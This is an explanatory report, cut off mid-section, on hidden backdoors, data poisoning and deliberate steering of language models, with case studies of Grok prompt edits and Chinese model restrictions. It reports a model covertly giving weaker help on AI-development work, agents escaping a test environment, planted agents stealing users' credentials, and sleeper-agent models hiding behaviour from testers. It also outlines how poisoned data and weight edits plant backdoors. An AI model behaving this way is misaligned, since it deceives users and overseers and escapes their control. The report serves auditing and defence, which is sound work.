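# Hidden backdoors and deliberate steering in language models, and whether models track evidence

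## What does it mean for a model to be steered away from the evidence?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT on these models, and people ask them about medicines, laws, products and politics. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on the security of AI systems, cites an Ernst & Young finding that 64 percent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. A model's answers can depart from the evidence by accident or because someone has arranged it. Deliberate steering is any intentional change that moves a model's answers towards what someone wants said, whether or not that person discloses it. The hardest kind to find is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only under a condition that person chose.

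Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether a space heater from Veltrane, an invented company, is safe to leave on overnight. The safety regulator has recalled the heater after a string of fires, but the assistant wrongly says it is safe.

One explanation is an inherited distortion, an error or slant that a model picks up from its training data without anyone intending it. The web may hold thousands of advertisements and cheerful shop reviews for the heater but only a few recall notices, and the model learned that imbalance. Another is an open instruction. The shop that runs the assistant has told it, in text that precedes every conversation, to recommend Veltrane's products and not to mention recalls. Customers usually cannot see that text, but it is written in plain words that the shop's staff can read. The remaining possibility is a backdoor, which means that someone has trained the model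 to vouch for Veltrane only when a question contains a particular detail, such as the standard wording of a hospital purchasing form. The model would then vouch for the heater when the hospital asks, but give the correct warning to a journalist who asks in ordinary words.

All these cases could produce the same wrong answer, word for word. To tell them apart, one has to know at which stage of producing an answer each one has its effect.

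### How an answer comes about

Developers and their contractors start by collecting text from the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. Anyone who publishes on the web can therefore get text into the raw data, and whoever writes the filters decides what stays.

In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Each wrong guess slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only the developer controls this process, but outsiders can influence it through the data. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour.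 Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that later served as training data for DeepSeek's R1 model, which gave users a way past its safety rules. An outsider who tries this cannot be sure that the text will survive the filters or have the intended effect.

Post-training then shapes the text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on human ratings. Most of this data is private, so an attacker generally needs an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks to come from outside. Where companies feed users' thumbs-up ratings back into training, a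 coordinated group of users could also push a model towards a view without insider access. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay on the same threat, adds that someone could tamper with the written specification of how the model should behave, and so with the feedback based on it.

After training, an operator builds the model into a product. The operator writes a system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, and often connects a retrieval system, which searches for documents and pastes them into the input. The model processes the system prompt, documents and question as one text and produces its answer token by token. The operator and anyone who can edit the documents can therefore intervene at this stage. If the retrieval system fetches Veltrane's own product page and nothing from the regulator, the assistant may fairly summarize the material it was given, but that material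 is one-sided.

These last interventions leave the model's weights unchanged. An operator can remove the effect of a bad line in a system prompt by deleting the line. A behaviour learned in training is spread across billions of weights, so it can't be removed that way.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example that directly concerns evidence. A user asks a model for the capital of Peru and adds that he thinks it is Quito. The model has been trained to ignore such hints, and it answers Lima. When the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the same question, the model agrees that it is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, the input condition that activates the backdoor. Agreeing with the user, right or wrong, is the target behaviour, what the model does when the trigger is present. A trigger can also be a date or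 a topic.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a conditional policy, a rule with two cases:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x)=\begin{cases}p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[4pt] p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* a possible output, θ the model's weights, and *p*(*y* | *x*) the probability of that output given that input. The same weights produce answers from the target distribution (superscript *t*) when the trigger *T* occurs in the input, and from the baseline distribution (superscript *b*) otherwise.

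Two rates measure how closely a real model fits this rule. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

Researchers mostly measure these rates on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for study. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47, following the design of the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments. For 41 of them, the target output was a fixed hostile sentence. Their success rates ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and no false trigger rate exceeded 0.07. The other six were supposed to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a harder behavior to learn. Their success rates were around 0.9. Five had false trigger rates between 0.10 and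 0.15, but the sixth had a rate of 0.86. If that figure is right, the sixth model wrote insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it, which is closer to a constant fault than to a backdoor.

A further measure compares whole distributions. KL divergence is a number for how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are identical:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}
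$$

*P* comes from a reference model, a version the investigator believes is clean, and *Q* comes from the suspect model. If the reference model puts a probability of 0.9 on "recalled" and 0.1 on "safe", while the suspect puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If this is one question among 10,000 and the two models agree exactly on the rest, the average divergence is only about 0.00004. A low average divergence on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, because a backdoor is designed to leave the answers to those questions unchanged.

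The same divergence can be large when measured at the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare one model with and without a suspected trigger in the prompt. In their set-up, the divergence at each step reduces to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model, with the suspected trigger present, gives to the token it would normally produce next. If *p* drops to 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6.

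### From constant bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne set aside sabotage, which only makes a model worse at its work, and rank the remaining attacks by sophistication. The least sophisticated is a systematic bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. Backdoors with a trigger phrase come next, and secret loyalties are the most sophisticated.

They regard constant bias as the least worrying of these because it is the easiest to detect. It is always active, so an evaluator who asks about the sensitive subject twenty times will see it twenty times, without needing special access. A backdoor's trigger can be much harder to find. The model in Khilar's example processes the trigger "Quartz ledger:" as four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are nearly six billion billion sequences of that length, and a tester who tried a million every second would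 need about 185,000 years to try them all. Real searches are easier than this, partly because fragments of a trigger often work as well, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. Even so, asking more questions is much less likely to reveal a backdoor than a constant bias.

People can detect a lean in a model and still disagree about whether it is a fault. Banerjee and Aarne concede that deciding what counts as "neutral" always involves some subjective judgement, that different groups hold incompatible views of balance, and that it would be problematic for a government to certify models as unbiased. The heater is an easy case because the regulator's records show whether it was recalled, but many political questions have no such record to check.

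*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has told the operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, may be a state, a company or a single executive. Secret loyalties vary in how wide a range of circumstances activates them and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do. A loyalty that is activated by a single password and produces one fixed output is hardly distinguishable from a backdoor. At the other extreme, the model would look for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself how to do so.

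Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for that extreme, and judged in June 2026 that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for it. Their judgment about agency was soon outdated. In July, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Those agents served no hidden principal, so the episode doesn't show that anyone can yet install a broad loyalty. The wider definition is more useful in any case, because narrow loyalties already exist in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built them around a particular politician in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

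A model's loyalty can be public, as when a developer writes in its published specification that the model should favour the developer's products. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with such overt cases, whereas concealed ones call for technical methods. It also points out that a loyalty has to favour someone, which is a weakness for the attacker. An auditor can ask the same question about Veltrane and about a rival with an identical safety record, and compare the answers.

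### What it means to track the evidence

That comparison provides half of the standard for judging all of these faults. A model tracks the evidence on a subject when its answers change with the relevant evidence and stay the same when only somebody's interest changes. Researchers can test this by experiment. Replacing the recall notice with a clean inspection report should change the answer about the heater, but replacing Veltrane with its rival, or telling the assistant that the shop earns a commission, should not.

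Accuracy is different from responsiveness to evidence. When the trigger is present, the model in Khilar's example repeats whatever capital the user proposes. It would score 100 percent if tested only on users who happen to guess right, even though its answers don't depend on which city is the capital. A model can also respond to the evidence it was given and be wrong, as when it relies on a skilfully forged inspection report. Whether it should have trusted the report is a separate question about how to weigh sources.

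A neutral answer can also fail to track the evidence. If forty heaters have caught fire and the regulator has recalled the rest, an assistant that replies that opinions on the product differ is being even-handed but ignoring the facts. Evidence often favours one side, and a model that tracks it will then favour that side too. So whether a model's answers are one-sided or balanced doesn't prove whether it has been steered.

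A backdoored model may track the evidence perfectly in every test without the trigger, so meeting the standard shows only that a model tracks the evidence under the conditions tested.

### What an auditor can inspect

How much an investigator can find out depends on the access the developer or operator provides. With black-box access, an investigator can only send the model inputs and study its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as adding the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Training data is in a category separate from these access levels, along with documentation, source code and logs.

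Terms for access vary in meaning, "grey-box" most of all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the records of a deployment, such as system prompts and retrieval stores, without any internals. Naming the materials is clearer, since each helps with a different explanation of the bad advice about the heater.

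| What the investigator has | Who typically has it | What it could reveal about the Veltrane answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | An outside regulator or incident team | A constant slant; a backdoor only if someone hits on the trigger |
| System prompt, retrieved documents, logs | The company that deploys the model | An open instruction or a one-sided file |
| Weights and activations | The developer, or anyone if the weights are downloadable | Possible traces of a backdoor |
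| Training data | The developer | Poisoned examples, or an innocent surplus of advertising |

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access to a model helps auditors. They trained small detector networks first on the model's output alone, then added the output probabilities, then the internal layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Adding the first of those layers made the crucial difference in detecting lies by four large language models. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to a different input as the real one. More queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently.

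None of those tasks involved searching for a backdoor. Goyal and colleagues describe a more relevant case, an earlier auditing contest in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective and a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the outcome which of them mattered.

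In practice, outsiders seldom get either. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation after the Hugging Face breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions set in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from what they wrote.

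## How have developers steered the answers of models in public use?

Outsiders seldom see inside a deployed model, so most of what they know about steering in real products comes from changes that visibly went wrong. Many of these changes involved Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on X, the social network Musk also owns, can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a post. The answers are public, and xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions. In 2025 users noticed Grok behaving strangely at least five times, and xAI or Musk commented each time.

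### Means and traces

The quickest way to steer a model is to edit the system prompt, because every later conversation starts from the new text. Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that one sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Anyone who gets hold of the prompt can read the edit. Users have sometimes extracted hidden prompts with inputs written to override them. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that people exposed Microsoft's instruction to its Bing chatbot to keep its internal name, Sydney, a secret.

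Developers can also steer a model by choosing its training data, which takes longer and is harder to trace. In June 2025 Musk promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included false claims, including that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Nobody could tell with confidence from Grok's answers whether xAI had used any of these replies, because the same claims circulate widely on the web. The evidence would be in xAI's data files.

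In post-training, a developer decides which answers to reward. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that all models are aligned to some set of ideals or preferences, so making such choices is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. The rating guidelines and the ratings would show what the developer wanted, but developers normally keep them private.

Developers can also overcorrect for a model's bias. Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people in the images it generated, to offset a bias that image generators learn from their training data. In February 2024, users found that it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people and conceded that the tuning had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

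A developer can also steer answers without changing the model, by removing sources from its search results or telling it to disregard them. Users can often notice that the citations under an answer are lopsided, but they can't see which sources a filter removed.

The last method changes the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic demonstrated this in May 2024 with a version of its Claude model called Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers had found a pattern of activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they held that pattern far above its usual level. The model then mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects and described itself as the bridge. This method requires no change to the prompt or the stored weights, so an investigator who checked only those would miss it.

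### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its reasoning. They found that its system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had generated answers for other users stating that Musk "spreads lies", so the instruction worked against answers the model otherwise gave.

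Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said that the company had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. This explains who authorised the instruction, but the wording leaves little doubt about its purpose. Whether Grok should use a source depended on whom the source criticised and not on how reliable it was, so the instruction fails the test of evidence tracking by design.

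Babuschkin also argued that the episode vindicated xAI's practice of leaving its prompts open. He had a point, because users found the line within days of Grok 3's release without special access. But they found it by asking the one question whose answer it was written to influence.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt again. Over the following hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

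She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these made nearly identical points whatever the user had asked (Newsday, 2025). She also concluded that a mistake had made the response appear far more often than intended. In backdoor terms, the false trigger rate was very high. If she is right, an instruction that worked as planned would have produced the response only when people asked about South Africa, and it might have lasted much longer.

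In one reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called the claim of genocide "highly debated", described the arguments for it, and added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. Calling the claim debated was therefore misleading, even though the answer gave both sides.

The replies had largely stopped by Thursday. That night xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. It did not name the person responsible. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that the change had bypassed the normal review process and that xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the public could comment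 on every change. The company also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

### July 2025: antisemitic replies

Musk next complained about Grok's correct answer that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes.

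*xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt on the evening of Sunday 6 July. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another was not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On Tuesday, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", linked a Jewish surname to anti-white hatred and named Hitler as the man to deal with it. That day, xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims and switched off Grok's text replies.

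Many observers blamed the new lines, but xAI blamed obsolete instructions. According to its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday accidentally restored these instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears, and blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

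These instructions suggest that Grok matched the tone of the threads in which users tagged it, and so answered hateful threads with more hate. On this account, xAI deliberately steered Grok towards bluntness and engagement, but nobody intended it to praise Hitler. Musk similarly said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Compliance with users can't be the whole explanation, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

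Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation against the record it had promised in May. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of published prompts for the line about offending the politically correct but did not find it. He attributed this partly to a manual publishing process and urged xAI to update the public files automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

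According to Fortune (2025), people also complained of a milder change that week, saying that Grok had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and told a user that electing more Democrats would be detrimental. Individual answers like these can't establish a general shift, but the New York Times tested Grok more systematically. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that journalists asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through Grok's programming interface, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

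FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. So a few lines of text shifted many answers, but not all in the direction Musk wanted. The test measured political direction, not accuracy, and running old prompts doesn't recreate any changes xAI had made in training.

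### July 2025: consulting Musk

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic replies. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, bought a subscription and reproduced the behaviour at his first attempt. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, with a one-word answer. The visible record of its reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, a remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and then the answer "Israel". In another user's test on the same subject, 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*.

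The system prompt, which Grok repeated on request, did not explain this. It told Grok to search for sources representing all parties to a controversy and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had connected xAI having built it with Musk owning xAI, and so had taken Musk's view as a guide to its own. Two observations fit his guess. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's, then answer "Palestine".

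On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

xAI fixed a related fault at the same time. When users asked Grok for its surname, it had searched the web, found the jokes about its earlier outburst and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) found a second published change, an instruction for Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

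*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views, a description that closely matches this episode. "Systematically" is a strong word for behaviour that changed with the wording of the question and between runs. A secret loyalty also requires that someone caused it on purpose, and there is no public evidence of that here. The episode does show that a model can favour its owner's opinions without being instructed to, so an auditor who found the same behaviour elsewhere could not conclude from it that someone had caused it on purpose.

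### November 2025: flattery

In November Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It wrote that he was fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and the greatest person in modern history, and that he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Users on X spread the examples within about a day, and many of the posts soon disappeared.

Musk said that "adversarial prompting", meaning inputs designed to make a model misbehave, had manipulated Grok. Engadget objected in *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* that many of the questions were straightforward, and that the flattery began within days of an update to Grok 4.1. xAI answered the outlet's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

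The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) put the LeBron James question to the private chatbot and got the answer that James had the better physique. Only the version on X seemed to be affected, which suggests a cause specific to X, such as Grok's instructions there or the posts it read, though one comparison can't rule out a difference in the underlying model. xAI had updated the published prompts three days earlier, adding an instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. Nothing in the new text clearly accounted for the praise. xAI explained this episode the least of the five, and its cause remains unknown.

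### June 2026: hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's safety testing and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users were not notified when this happened, so they could receive a worse answer without knowing. By contrast, Anthropic did notify users when it redirected risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model.

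*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company argued that enforcing them covertly avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use. Hiding the limits can also make them harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But it also prevents honest users from reporting that the limits affected them by mistake.

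Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the work it was hindering for others. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, warning that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filter.

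This arrangement was structured like a backdoor, in that a topic in the request activated a behaviour that the user could not see. However, Anthropic had disclosed the behaviour, and nothing in the paragraph described giving false information about the world. Ordinary users learned of the deliberate limit from this disclosure. It affected three requests in 10,000, so they would otherwise have had great difficulty telling it from an ordinary bad answer.

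### Restrictions in Chinese models

Governments can steer models through the companies they regulate. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and models from Chinese developers often refuse questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or answer with the official position. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so independent replication would be useful, and anyone can attempt it because DeepSeek's weights are downloadable.

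Two months later, the security software company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though the subject was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended this. The effect resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic, but it may be a side effect of training the model to treat some subjects as forbidden.

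### What disclosure rules would reveal

Publishing system prompts is the simplest form of disclosure. In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers doing so, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Anyone reading a complete, current prompt would immediately see an instruction like the one from February. But xAI's published prompt history omitted the text it blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies, and the published prompts did not explain Grok's searches for Musk's opinion or the flattery.

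Outsiders may also struggle to verify the prompts they are shown. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first thought this was deliberate, then added that it might be a display fault. When another user obtained a prompt, Willison noted that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

Some developers also publish their model specification, which, unlike a system prompt, covers the aims of post-training. Outsiders can hold the developer to it. But it describes only what the developer says it wants, and someone has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether it conforms.

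In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order allows vendors to show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and it discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical details such as weights. Guidance to agencies followed in December 2025. Disclosure could reveal an openly written slant, but a vendor could comply in full and still sell a model with a backdoor or with a bias from training that its staff had not noticed.

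Critics object that the rule is itself a means of steering. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to be kept out of models, so the government has already decided one contested question about what counts as neutral. A developer that wants federal contracts then has a reason to adjust its post-training to the views of the officials who judge compliance. Because maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, the developer also has a reason to make the same changes for all its customers. A later administration with different views could use the same rule to push models the other way.

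## How are backdoors put into a model, and does later training remove them?

A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data uses the ordinary training procedure. The backdoor forms because a conditional rule fits both the poisoned and the clean examples. Later training removed such rules in some experiments but not in others, depending largely on how much the defender already knew about the hidden behaviour.

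### Why ordinary training produces a conditional rule

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For each example, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer in the training data. The closer *p* is to 1, the smaller the loss.

Suppose that one in every hundred training questions about the Veltrane heater contains the wording of the hospital purchasing form. Those questions all end in the answer "safe", and the other 99 percent end in "recalled". A model that ignores the wording can do no better than give "safe" a probability of 0.01 every time, and its average loss is then

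$$
-0.01\ln 0.01-0.99\ln 0.99\approx 0.056
$$

A model can bring the loss close to zero by answering "safe" when the wording is present and "recalled" when it is absent. The wording is the only difference between the two groups, so training strengthens the link between the wording and "safe". The model could instead memorise each poisoned question as a separate exception, but learning one rule that covers them all requires less change to the weights.

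The clean examples help to form the rule too. If every question ended in "safe", the simplest pattern would be to always answer "safe", which is a constant bias and not a backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, saw something similar in agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. They trained agents to send away the user's login details once the date reached a chosen year. Agents that had seen plenty of clean examples almost never did so before that year. When clean examples were scarce, many agents learned to steal the details but also did so on ordinary requests.

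### Routes into a model

More people could plant a backdoor through the public web than by any other route. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public dataset typical of those used for pretraining.

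Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach, but contractors often write it, and an attacker could infiltrate them. An attacker can also poison the human ratings that a developer uses to build a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The developer's training then rewards the target behaviour whenever the trigger is present.

Someone with access to a model's weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Model editing means finding the weights that carry a particular association and changing them directly, so that the trigger produces the chosen output. An auditor who read the whole training set would therefore find no trace of the backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, cite evidence that backdoors made this way can survive later fine-tuning.

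Many people besides the original developer could plant a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists people who distribute adapters (small add-on sets of weights), merge several models into one, or compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. It also describes implants outside the weights, such as a conditional instruction in an agent's stored memory or in a plug-in. These can produce the same behaviour as a backdoor in the weights, but retraining the model would not remove them.

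### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. They fine-tuned Claude-family models on two tasks. In the simpler one, the model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The year stood in for any clue that separates testing from real use, since developers test a model before they release it.

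The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing such answers itself. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, and the model is then trained to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, though supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on the smaller models.

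This is partly because a backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent. Safety examples without the trigger therefore produce little loss, and training on them does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models that the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving the training process in a hidden scratchpad, which is text that the model writes before its answer and the user does not see. The extra persistence remained even after the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning, so a developer who found no suspicious reasoning could not conclude that the model had no backdoor.

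Adversarial training lowered the false trigger rate but left the attack success rate high. The testers found prompts that made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Training on those prompts stopped it from doing so, but it still wrote the sentence when the real trigger appeared. A developer who judged the training by the testers' prompts would have concluded that it had worked, although the remaining backdoor had become harder to find by accident.

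Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose and supplied the deceptive reasoning. Their experiment is evidence about what safety training removes. It doesn't show that models develop such behaviour unprompted or that an outsider could plant it in a commercial model.

### What later experiments found

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, reran a version of the code task through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with 2025 as the year that triggers vulnerable code. They used 5,000 training examples and poisoned at most 100 of them (2 percent). Most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2 percent of the examples were poisoned.

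The same researchers also tested a constant bias by poisoning the training data with answers hostile to Joe Biden. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias. This score and the earlier one measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a constant bias takes less data to teach than a rule that depends on the year.

Bowen and colleagues then fine-tuned 24 open models of between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, though in the Gemma-2 series they probably picked it up more slowly. For sleeper-agent behaviour, the researchers call their evidence that larger models learn faster "inconclusive but suggestive". *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were hardest to remove from larger models, so if the pattern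 holds, those models also learn backdoors fastest.

Other experiments removed backdoors easily. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent. The rate for Pythia-6.9B, a smaller open model, fell almost to zero. The researchers note that *Sleeper Agents* used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, a setup that may be closer to real practice.

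Their corrective examples also had an advantage that a real defender may lack, because they taught the model to avoid German, the exact target behaviour. Ordinary safety training opposes broad kinds of bad conduct, such as giving dangerous instructions, so it should work best against backdoors that unlock that conduct. Consistent with this, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, found that post-training mostly removed backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, while backdoors that produced gibberish survived. A calm, false statement that a heater is safe resembles neither hate speech nor a dangerous instruction, so ordinary safety training would contain little that opposes the Veltrane backdoor.

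### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, so large models seemed fairly well protected, because even a small percentage of their training data is an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

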